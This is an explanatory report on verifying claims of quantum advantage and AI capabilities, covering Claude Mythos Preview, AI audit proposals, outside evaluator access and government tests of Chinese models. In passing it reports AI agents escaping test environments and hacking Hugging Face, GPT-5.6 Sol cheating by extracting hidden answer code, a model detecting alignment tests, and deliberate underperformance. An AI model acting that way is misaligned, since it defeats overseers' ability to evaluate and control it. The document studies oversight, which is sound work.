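| Flat lattices | Tindall and colleagues: lower error than the annealer | D-Wave did not claim an advantage here |
| Diamond lattices | Tindall and colleagues: hundreds of qubits | Four-spin quantities |
| Cubic lattices | Tindall and colleagues: up to 54 qubits, with errors similar to the annealer's | Larger cases |
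| Biclique lattices | Sels: approximate averages for up to 256 qubits; Wiersema: 72 qubits | Detailed results for the largest cases, with D-Wave's exact layout |
| Couplings of +1 and −1 | None of these three papers tests them | All of the larger cases |

D-Wave's claim is much weaker than it was, but nobody has reproduced its hardest cases, so calling it "overturned" in May 2026 was too strong. By September, D-Wave's statement that the biclique cases "remain beyond the reach of current classical methods" also looked much weaker.

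The claim may also change while critics are working on it. After Flatiron's first preprint, D-Wave's team extended its cubic simulations to 3,367 qubits, and King and colleagues wrote that they could easily design lattices that would defeat Flatiron's method. A company is free to make a new, harder claim, but the record should list it separately with its own date. Otherwise, critics could spend years refuting a claim the company no longer makes.

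### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. It said the model was a leap forward in both spotting flaws and working out how to exploit them. Most outsiders could not run the model, but Anthropic had described several of the flaws in detail, so anyone could test other models on those.

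AISLE, a startup with its own AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, did this within days. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight cheaper models the part of the FreeBSD operating system that contained one of the showcased flaws. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight flagged the code as vulnerable. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, the word fragments in which companies price AI use. The models had more trouble with the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which was subtler. One explained the whole problem, another explained part of it, and a third judged the code sound.

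Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security comes from the system around the model, including the software that chooses what to examine and checks the results. AISLE builds such a system and would benefit if customers agreed, while Anthropic has the opposite interest.

Mythos Preview had searched large programs, while Fort gave the models in this test the right function, along with background information and sometimes a hint about what to consider. He acknowledged this in his post and called the results an upper limit on how well the models would do in a fully automatic search. He argued that a good system would narrow the search in the same way before asking a model to look closely. That is plausible, but the test didn't include such a system, so it doesn't show how often one would select the right function.

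False alarms were a bigger problem. Chase Brower, a user of the social network X, gave one of the eight models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort called this a fair test and repeated it with more models. On the original code, they reported a flaw in all 20 runs. On the repaired code, the six models he ran three times each were right in only 6 of 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both versions.

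A program that printed "vulnerable" whatever the input would also have scored eight out of eight. If one function in a thousand has a serious flaw, a model that flags every flawed function and two thirds of the sound ones would raise about 666 false alarms for each real flaw. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code may well be lower, since repaired code closely resembles the flawed original and the prompts encouraged the models to look for problems. Even so, a test of detection needs sound code as well as flawed code.

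Fort answered that the false alarms supported his argument because they showed why a system needs a separate stage to filter a model's reports. He is right that filtering is necessary, but his best-known result was for models without filtering, and for most of them it now provides little evidence about whether they understood the flaw. The result for GPT-OSS-120b is stronger, although that model wrongly flagged a short piece of safe code in another of his tests.

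Brower could check the claim quickly because anyone can download that model and Fort had published the full transcripts. No outsider could do an equivalent check on Mythos Preview.

In June, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence on the two abilities that Anthropic had announced together and assessed each separately. For exploit development, the group's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of security tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in turning known flaws into working attacks.

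Some sceptics had said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good. Part of the disagreement came from testers using different checkpoints, or saved versions, of Mythos Preview, so both sides could cite genuine results. An early internal checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic released to its partners in April was much stronger, as the UK's tests on simulated networks also suggested. Some tests were also too easy to separate the two models, because both already scored near the maximum.

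Epoch AI found no comparable test of how well models discover flaws, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations had reported. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use, so people were also searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

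Reports from individual users differed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. But those tools had already examined curl, so few flaws may have been left to find. The partners had also received free use of the model, which might have made their assessments more generous.

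Epoch AI therefore thought it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. It thought the model had probably improved mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. A fairer test would give an old model and Mythos Preview the same unexamined programs, tools and budget, and have reviewers judge their reports without knowing which model wrote them.

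### Matching a rebuttal to the claim

D-Wave said that a critic must reproduce the full scope of its experiment. Whether this is right depends on what D-Wave was claiming. If it meant that *some* of its cases were beyond classical computers, a critic has to match all of them, because one unmatched case would make the claim true. If it meant that *every* case was out of reach, matching one is enough to refute it. D-Wave's concession about flat lattices rules out the second reading for the experiment as a whole, but in 2026 the company listed several types of hard case as still out of reach, and each of those needs a separate verdict.

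The size and difficulty of the critic's test matter too. A classical program that handles 500 qubits at the required accuracy can usually handle the same problem at 50, but one that succeeds at 50 may fail at 500. Fort's test was easier than the task in Anthropic's announcement because he had already found the code containing the flaw. His result counts against the idea that only an expensive model can recognise this flaw when shown it, but not against the claim that Mythos Preview is better at searching whole programs.

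This suggests a rule: *a rebuttal changes the verdict only on those parts of a claim that the critic tested under conditions at least as demanding as the original ones.* To apply it:

1. Copy the claim as its maker first stated it, then split it into parts that could be true or false separately.
2. For each part, compare the task, size, accuracy, budget and version in the original test with those in the rebuttal.
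3. Mark a part as refuted if the critic met or exceeded all of those conditions. If the critic met only some of them, mark it as weakened and list the differences.
4. Rewrite the headline so that it relies only on the parts that survive.

Under this rule, Q-CTRL's simulated results count as confirmed, its 3,000-fold speedup counts as refuted as a comparison with the best classical method, and its remaining lead counts as weakened until someone runs the 120-GPU calculation. A "refuted" verdict should include a date and whether the critic used something that was already available when the company made its claim.

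The rule shouldn't let a claimant dismiss a rebuttal over trivial differences. Sels left out the pairing of D-Wave's qubits, and if every such change disqualified a rebuttal, almost none would count. Whoever says a difference matters should have to explain why and, where possible, show that it changes the result. D-Wave did this for couplings of +1 and −1. Reviewers should also let critics use a well-tested trend to extend their results a little beyond the sizes they ran, as long as the extended results are recorded as estimates.

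### A public record for AI claims

An AI version of the Tracker would need an entry for each part of a claim, not one for each model. Here are two entries for Mythos Preview, using the public evidence as it stood in June 2026:

| | Entry 1: exploit development | Entry 2: discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model is far better than earlier models at turning known flaws into working attacks | The model is far better than earlier models at finding unknown flaws |
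| Made by | Anthropic, 7 April 2026 | Anthropic, 7 April 2026 |
| Version | The April release, not the early checkpoint | The April release, not the early checkpoint |
| Compared with | The trend in AI models since early 2025 | Earlier models with the same code, tools and budget |
| Evidence for | Epoch AI: about seven months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13) | Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose sharply, but so did spending on the search |
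| Evidence against | Some tests showed little or no lead over GPT-5.5, but several used the early checkpoint or were too easy | Fort: cheaper models flagged one flaw in isolated code, but most also flagged the repaired code; curl's maintainers saw little gain |
| Interests | Anthropic sells the model and ran some of the tests | AISLE builds a competing system; Anthropic's partners had free use |
| Status | Supported | Unresolved |
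| What would change it | An earlier model matching the scores with better tools | A comparison on unexamined code with equal budgets |
| Kept private | Working attacks on software that people still use | Names and details of flaws that nobody has fixed |

The "compared with" line in the second entry is a proposal, because Anthropic didn't specify a budget in its announcement. A developer that disagreed could ask for a different comparison, and the record would show both. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5, which would need its own entries.

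A claim that a model can't do something, such as carry out a particular attack, should start with a status like "no success so far". The entry would state how many people had tried, for how long, and with what tools and budget. The status shouldn't change to "supported" just because time has passed, since perhaps nobody tried. Rivals have a commercial reason to disprove a competitor's boast, but few people gain from proving that a competitor's model is more dangerous than its maker says. Someone would probably have to pay for those attempts, for example by offering a reward for the first success.

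Some evidence has to stay out of the public record. For cybersecurity, this includes working attacks, the location of unfixed flaws and prompts that reliably get a model to produce either. Much of it can be published once the software's maintainers have released a repair and users have had time to install it. For biology, there may never be a safe date to publish. A transcript showing how a model corrected a failed step in growing a virus would be as useful to an attacker in five years as it is now, so only vetted reviewers should see it. The record should also leave out test questions that testers plan to reuse.

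Each public entry can nearly always include the wording of the claim, the model version, the date, the number of attempts, the budget, the reviewers' names and interests, and the verdict. A hash of the private file would let reviewers confirm later that nobody had changed it. The entry should also list who has seen the private evidence. If only the developer's staff have seen it, the status should be "unchecked", however strong the developer says the evidence is.

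If an entry's status changes from "no success so far" to "refuted", attackers learn that the model can do the task and that it's worth trying. A tester who succeeds should therefore tell the developer and the relevant government body first, and the public entry should change once new safeguards are in place or a fixed deadline has passed. Without the deadline, a developer could keep the outdated "no success so far" on the record indefinitely by delaying the safeguards.

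## Giving outside checkers access to a company's unreleased model

Pan and Zhang could simulate Google's 2019 experiment without Google's permission because the circuit was public. But outsiders can't test an unreleased AI model without the model itself, and the company decides whether to provide it.

Publishing the model's weights would give outside checkers access, but it would also give attackers the model permanently. Outsiders could instead wait for the release, but by then the company will have decided that the model is safe enough, and its staff may have been using it for months. So some checking has to happen in confidence, and everyone else has to rely on the checkers' account. Quantum computing has one large programme that works like this.

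### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in mid-2024 to find out whether anyone can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. DARPA counts a machine as useful if the value of its computations exceeds its cost. Companies apply to take part, and DARPA pays them while a government team examines their plans.

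DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), a call for new entrants, describes three stages:

| Stage | Question | Length | What the company provides | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is the concept plausible? | 6 months | A report on the whole design, which it defends in person in month four | $1 million |
| B | Is the plan for building it credible? | About 12 months | A research plan, its main risks and the prototypes that would reduce them | $15 million |
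| C | Can the company build it, and will it work? | About 3 years | Components and prototypes for direct testing | $300 million |

In Stage C, DARPA's payments in any year can't exceed half of what the company spends on developing the machine, so the company has to risk its own money too.

Outside specialists help the government team. According to DARPA's answers to applicants' questions, all reviewers must sign strict agreements on conflicts of interest and data protection. DARPA may bar an organisation that helps with the checking from entering its own machine. DARPA judges each proposal against published criteria, not against other proposals, so one company can pass without another failing.

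DARPA keeps the proposals private and shares its findings with other parts of the US government. The public mostly learns which companies are in which stage. DARPA (2025) announced nearly 20 entrants in April 2025. On 8 October 2026, its list had two companies in Stage A, including Google, and seven in Stage B, including Quantinuum. Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft and PsiQuantum were in Stage C. In *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes the programme's managing director as saying that DARPA begins "moving from plans to proof" in this stage. DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033.

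The public learns very little when a company drops off DARPA's list. DARPA removes a company's name when the company finishes a stage and restores it only after the company signs a contract for the next one, so a missing name could mean that the design failed, that the company withdrew, or that the two sides are still negotiating. Promotion to the next stage is more informative, but it shows only that DARPA considers the design worth closer examination, and the machine may still not work.

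AI testing could copy several parts of this arrangement. The organisation that wants the answer pays for the check, the criteria are public, and reviewers can't easily have a stake in a rival. But a quantum company wants DARPA's reviewers to see its best work, while an AI developer hoping for a low score on a dangerous capability may not want reviewers to see the best its model can do. Stage C is also far too slow for AI, since a developer may release several models in three years.

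### A proposal for auditing AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (January 2026) proposed a system of outside audits for companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. They define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would need secure access to information that the company doesn't publish.

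The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, including its written reasoning; some filters switched off; written statements from the company | Some honest mistakes, mostly about one system |
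| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the model's internals; all safeguards removable; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions and computing use; staff interviews | More mistakes, including in how the company is run |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, detailed logs and authority to examine any concern | Subtler errors and some deliberate deception |
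| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Active attempts to deceive the auditor |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need new technology and organisations.

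At AAL-1 the auditor has to trust the company on basic matters, such as whether the version it supplies is the one it plans to release. At AAL-2 the auditor can identify a model by statistical patterns in its output, then check whether the deployed model has the same patterns. The auditor would also rerun some of the company's own tests to see whether the company had described them correctly.

An accurate audit of one model can still mislead readers about the company. For example, the flagship model may have good safeguards while an internal research model has broader permissions and weaker controls. A company may also relax a filter after the auditors leave, or protect its public service well but store its weights carelessly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, state the assumptions behind each finding, and withdraw a finding when its assumptions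 no longer hold.

To keep auditors independent, they propose:

- public disclosure of financial ties between auditor and company
- standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor
- a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry, in either direction
- auditors who choose their own measures, with companies allowed to correct factual errors but not to influence conclusions
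- a body that accredits auditors and can revoke the accreditation, similar to the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies

They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the paper's proposal. That isn't a reason to reject the proposal, but the audit levels themselves need to be tested. A developer could plant known faults, such as a false entry in a test log or a model trained to underperform, and see which levels of audit find them.

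### What each kind of access can test

The right kind of access depends on the claim:

| Access | What it adds | Claims it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | The tester can use the model as a customer would | Presence claims; claims about what customers can get from the model |
| The model's raw reasoning | The tester can look for shortcuts and signs of deliberate underperformance | Presence and absence claims |
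| A version without refusals | The tester can measure abilities that the model would normally decline to use | Superiority claims, including uplift; absence claims |
| Fine-tuning, or further training | The tester can bring out abilities that prompting misses | Absence claims, especially if attackers might obtain the weights |
| Internal records | The tester can see what the company tried and what it left out | Whether the company reported its tests fairly |

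For a presence claim, ordinary queries may be enough, since one sound demonstration settles it.

Ordinary queries are much less useful for checking a claim that a model lacks a capability. Suppose a model completes an attack in 2% of attempts because it usually refuses, while a version without refusals succeeds in 40%. The company could truthfully say that customers rarely get this help, but it would be wrong to say that the model can't provide it. A tester with ordinary access can't tell whether the model is unable to help or is refusing, and someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away.

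Checking a superiority claim requires a comparison as well as access to the model, and comparisons take time. The hypothetical eight-week uplift trial described earlier wouldn't fit into a six-week visit to a company, even if the checkers had perfect access.

A company can prevent a serious test without refusing any request by setting a low limit on how many attempts checkers can run at once. If each attempt takes eight hours, the 299 consecutive failures needed to conclude that a model's success rate is below 1% would take about 100 days to run one after another. Running ten attempts at once would cut that to ten days, and running fifty would cut it to two.

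Internal records help outside checkers detect selective reporting. If a company announces one impressive result, checkers can use its logs to find out whether that was one of two attempts or one of two hundred. They can also see which prompts and tools the company's testers used before concluding that the model had failed. Even complete records can't prove that a model lacks a capability, but they let outsiders judge how hard the company looked for it.

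### What outside testers could see in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the final version, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about its practices. This is roughly the access AAL-1 requires. METR (2026) began its summary of the results by warning that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

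The approved post was unflattering. METR had caught the model cheating on software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR warned that its measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated cheating attempts. So a right of approval doesn't always keep criticism from being published, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked for changes.

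Anthropic and then OpenAI later promised outsiders much more. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before the assessors published them, which is reasonable for a security flaw as long as the delay has a limit.

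In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have described their arrangements:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will cover training, testing and use inside OpenAI, within agreed limits, and may explain those limits publicly.
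- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception, starting in early December. Its staff will see raw reasoning, many records of past runs and documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it.

Transluce negotiated some useful protections. It controls the content of its report, and will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. But OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, can request redactions, and has barred Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The ban on publishing is probably the most serious restriction, because the public has no other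 way of checking those models.

Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of evaluators and the investigations but said OpenAI appeared to be retreating from the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader review in early 2027, so it is too early to say that OpenAI has broken its promise.

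Government institutes also test unreleased models and publish some of their findings. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. This is awkward for Anthropic because it makes good behaviour in such tests harder to interpret.

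### Commitments and legal powers

Voluntary audits may soon become more common. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies also agreed to form internal safety teams. Stelling and colleagues studied the published policies of twelve companies and gave seven of them a score of zero on internal audit.

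The deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. The first auditors may therefore start work before they have standards to audit against. Hiring an auditor also doesn't determine what the auditor can see or publish, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm that only reads its policies.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, request access to a model and its source code, and fine a provider that refuses.

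It is less clear whether these powers cover unreleased models. The Commission has reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest before release, when an outside check could do the most good.

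### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside checkers also depend on employees who can tell them where the records are and which figures are misleading. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely those employees can talk.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

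OpenAI said an investigation had found that the dismissed researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

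The researchers disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was working out its policies as it went along. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

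Wang said OpenAI gave a different reason in her case, that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. The three also denied leaking information to the press.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said at the time. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can share information in good faith and for a good purpose and still break a rule. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for not discussing former employees in detail.

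Whoever is right, the dismissals could make outside checks less effective. An employee who fears losing their job over a frank answer to METR may answer narrowly or refer the question to the lawyers. METR would then learn less, even under the same contract. But a company that couldn't discipline people for mishandling secrets would be reluctant to give any outsider access.

Clear rules would help with both problems. Before a review starts, the company and the checker could agree in writing what each contact may share and who will decide unclear cases, perhaps within two days. They could keep a log of questions and refusals, and the checker could have the right to report publicly if the company removes a contact during the review. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organisations, and OpenAI's protocols for the November pilots have a section on discussions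 with employees.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to limit auditors' access. METR is one of the four organisations in the November programme, so the work has continued. Access fell short of Altman's pledge, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

### Objections to outside access

Giving outsiders access to an unreleased model creates a security risk, because a spy could bribe them or a thief could steal their laptops. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. They propose letting a few auditors see the most sensitive material on site, under strict agreements, and using AI to summarise what the company can't share directly. Transluce's staff will similarly work at OpenAI on OpenAI's devices. Most checks don't require anyone to copy the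 weights. Some risk remains, which is a good reason to grant only the access needed to check a claim.

A company that releases a model every few months can't wait a year for each audit, and there aren't many qualified auditors. Testers can save time by starting during training, as Apollo Research plans to do. An auditor could also review things that change slowly, such as security and decision-making, once a year, and test each new model only for the abilities that matter most. Audits would still be expensive, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it checked. Universities and small developers may need a cheaper option.

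An auditor who depends on a company for income may soften its findings to keep the contract. Transluce avoids part of this problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. But Transluce still needs OpenAI's agreement for the broader review in 2027, and a critical report could put that at risk, so it may face similar pressure. Under a stronger arrangement, all the large developers would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would choose the auditors and guarantee them access for several years.

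*Leaked test questions.* A company may be able to record the private questions that testers run on its computers, and those questions could end up in the next model's training data. If the questions test for a dangerous capability, the company could train a model to refuse or fail those particular questions, which would make it look safer than it is. The contract should forbid the company from keeping the questions or training on them, and a separate team could check the company's logs. Testers should also hold back some questions for later models, so they can spot a leak by comparing scores on the used and held-back questions.

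### Judging whether a check was independent

A bad answer to one of these questions shows where the company could have influenced a finding, though the finding may still be true.

1. **Who chose the checker?** It is better if a government or an independent body did. If the company did, it should say whether it approached others first.
2. **Who paid, and who controls future access?** Look for money, free computing, shares, and hopes of a later contract.
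3. **Could the company reject individual staff?** It should have to give a reason, such as a security concern, and the report should say how often it did so.
4. **Who chose the tests?** The checker should have been free to add tests and follow up surprises.
5. **Which version did the checker test?** The report should name it and say how the checker confirmed that it matched the released or internally used model.
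6. **Was the access enough for the claim?** For a claim that a model lacks an ability, the checker should at least have had a version without refusals, and preferably fine-tuning.
7. **How much time and computing did the checker have?** The report should give the number of days, people and attempts.
8. **What did the company refuse?** The checker should be able to list refused requests and say how they affected the conclusions.
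9. **Could employees speak freely?** Look for written rules about what they could share, and a way for the checker to talk to them without their managers.
10. **Who could change or delay the report?** A right to correct errors and remove dangerous details is reasonable. A right to approve the conclusions is not.
11. **Did anyone outside the company see the full version?** If the public report has redactions, a regulator or another body with the power to act should have the complete text.

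## Checking claims made by governments

Rivalry between researchers in China and the United States helped correct several claims of quantum advantage. Physicists in Beijing simulated Google's 2019 experiment, and Google researchers imitated the output of USTC's photonic machine. Of the eleven claims LaRose lists, five came from USTC and three from Google. LaRose counts Google's 2023 paper as a challenge to both of USTC's random-circuit claims. A group that included USTC researchers refuted Google's first claim.

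The critics could do this because the other side had published its data. Both sides also accepted the same task, so neither could dismiss a result as irrelevant. And a physicist who overturned a foreign rival's claim gained a good publication and some fame.

These conditions hold only partly between governments that make claims about AI. A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights gives the US government everything it needs to test the model. The leading US models are closed, so Chinese testers can at best use them as customers do. Both countries can run tests written by universities, but each also has secret tests. The rewards differ most, because an intelligence agency that finds a hidden ability in a rival's model may gain more by keeping it secret, and a ministry is more likely to publish findings that suit its government.

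### American tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published evaluations of several Chinese models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* ranks that model as the most capable from China when it was released in November 2025. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

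To compare models that haven't all attempted the same tasks, CAISI used item response theory in its report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The method comes from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. In its simplest form:

> chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>difficulty − ability</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, it succeeds about 73% of the time. Testers can look up when a US model first reached the same ability and express the gap in months. This single number is easy to understand, but it depends on the mix of tasks. If testers add tasks of a kind that US models happen to do well, the gap grows.

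In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test in which a model is given a known flaw and must build a complete working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

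TechInformed adds that GLM-5.2 scored 24%. It also reports that K3 never ran commands of its choice on the target in 41 tasks involving V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The gap is too large to be mostly chance, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The institutes didn't name the US models, so outsiders can't check the 76.2% average.
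- K3 took only some of the planned kinds of test because of how it was hosted. The estimate of its overall ability relied on ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error.
- Nobody outside can tell whether the testers worked as hard to get good results from K3 as from the US models, which they probably knew better.
- The Department of Commerce promotes US industry, and its evaluators published a finding that US products were better.

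The UK's participation helps somewhat with the last problem, although the UK is a close ally.

The institutes tested the US models with their system-level safeguards switched off. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but criminals don't get those versions. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped with exploits and attacks without resistance. K3 may therefore be more useful to someone whose requests a stronger US model would refuse, so the 76.2% average is a poor baseline for judging how much K3 adds to the threat.

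Moonshot has since published K3's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can now repeat the tests or run those that the hosting arrangements had prevented. A Chinese institute that thought the score too low could publish a higher one along with its method, much as Google's rivals did with their simulations.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot reported that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. K3 had scored 33%.

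If Moonshot used the same test as the two institutes, its score for K3 was within a percentage point of theirs. That would be a good example of a developer and two foreign governments agreeing. It would also mean the July comparison was out of date within three months, because the new model's reduced score is above the top US models' July average.

When Moonshot made the announcement, it had not yet released the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that until then nobody outside the company could check its numbers. The weights became public on 4 November. Outsiders can now test some parts of the claim but not others:

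| Part of the claim | Can outsiders test it? |
|---|---|
| The released model scores 81% | Yes, if they can get the same test and set-up |
| An earlier version scored 90.5% | No, because Moonshot didn't release that version |
| Removing the material caused the fall | Only partly, because a proper comparison needs both versions |
| The lost ability is hard to restore | Yes, by training the released model further |

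If the test had 100 independent tasks, the 9.5-point fall would be slightly less than two standard errors, which is just small enough to be due to chance. Moonshot could make the comparison more convincing by publishing the number of tasks and attempts. It could also let a trusted outsider run the 90.5% version on Moonshot's own computers.

For safety, the most useful question is how easily someone could restore the ability. A tester could answer it as follows:

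1. Measure the released model on hacking tasks that nobody has published.
2. Train one copy on public descriptions of past attacks and on practice exercises.
3. Train another copy for the same length of time on ordinary programming, to see how much any extra training helps.
4. Measure both copies on the same unpublished tasks, and record how much the training cost.

If the first copy reached about 90% for a few thousand dollars while the second stayed near 81%, Moonshot's removal would give little protection. If reaching that level cost millions of dollars, the removal would stop most criminals but not a government.

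Retraining could probably restore some of the ability. Kimi, Moonshot's own site, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top, and the model kept the general programming skill that hacking depends on. However, retraining it would be expensive. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter, a tester would need 35 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it, and more to train it. A tester who succeeds should keep the recipe private, for the same reason that Moonshot removed the material.

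Moonshot also had reasons to report a fall. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) notes that China had proposed export controls the week before that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a narrower promise than making a model that can't hack, and 81% is consistent with it. With public weights, readers can check the claim without deciding how far to trust the company's motives.

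### Secret findings about encryption

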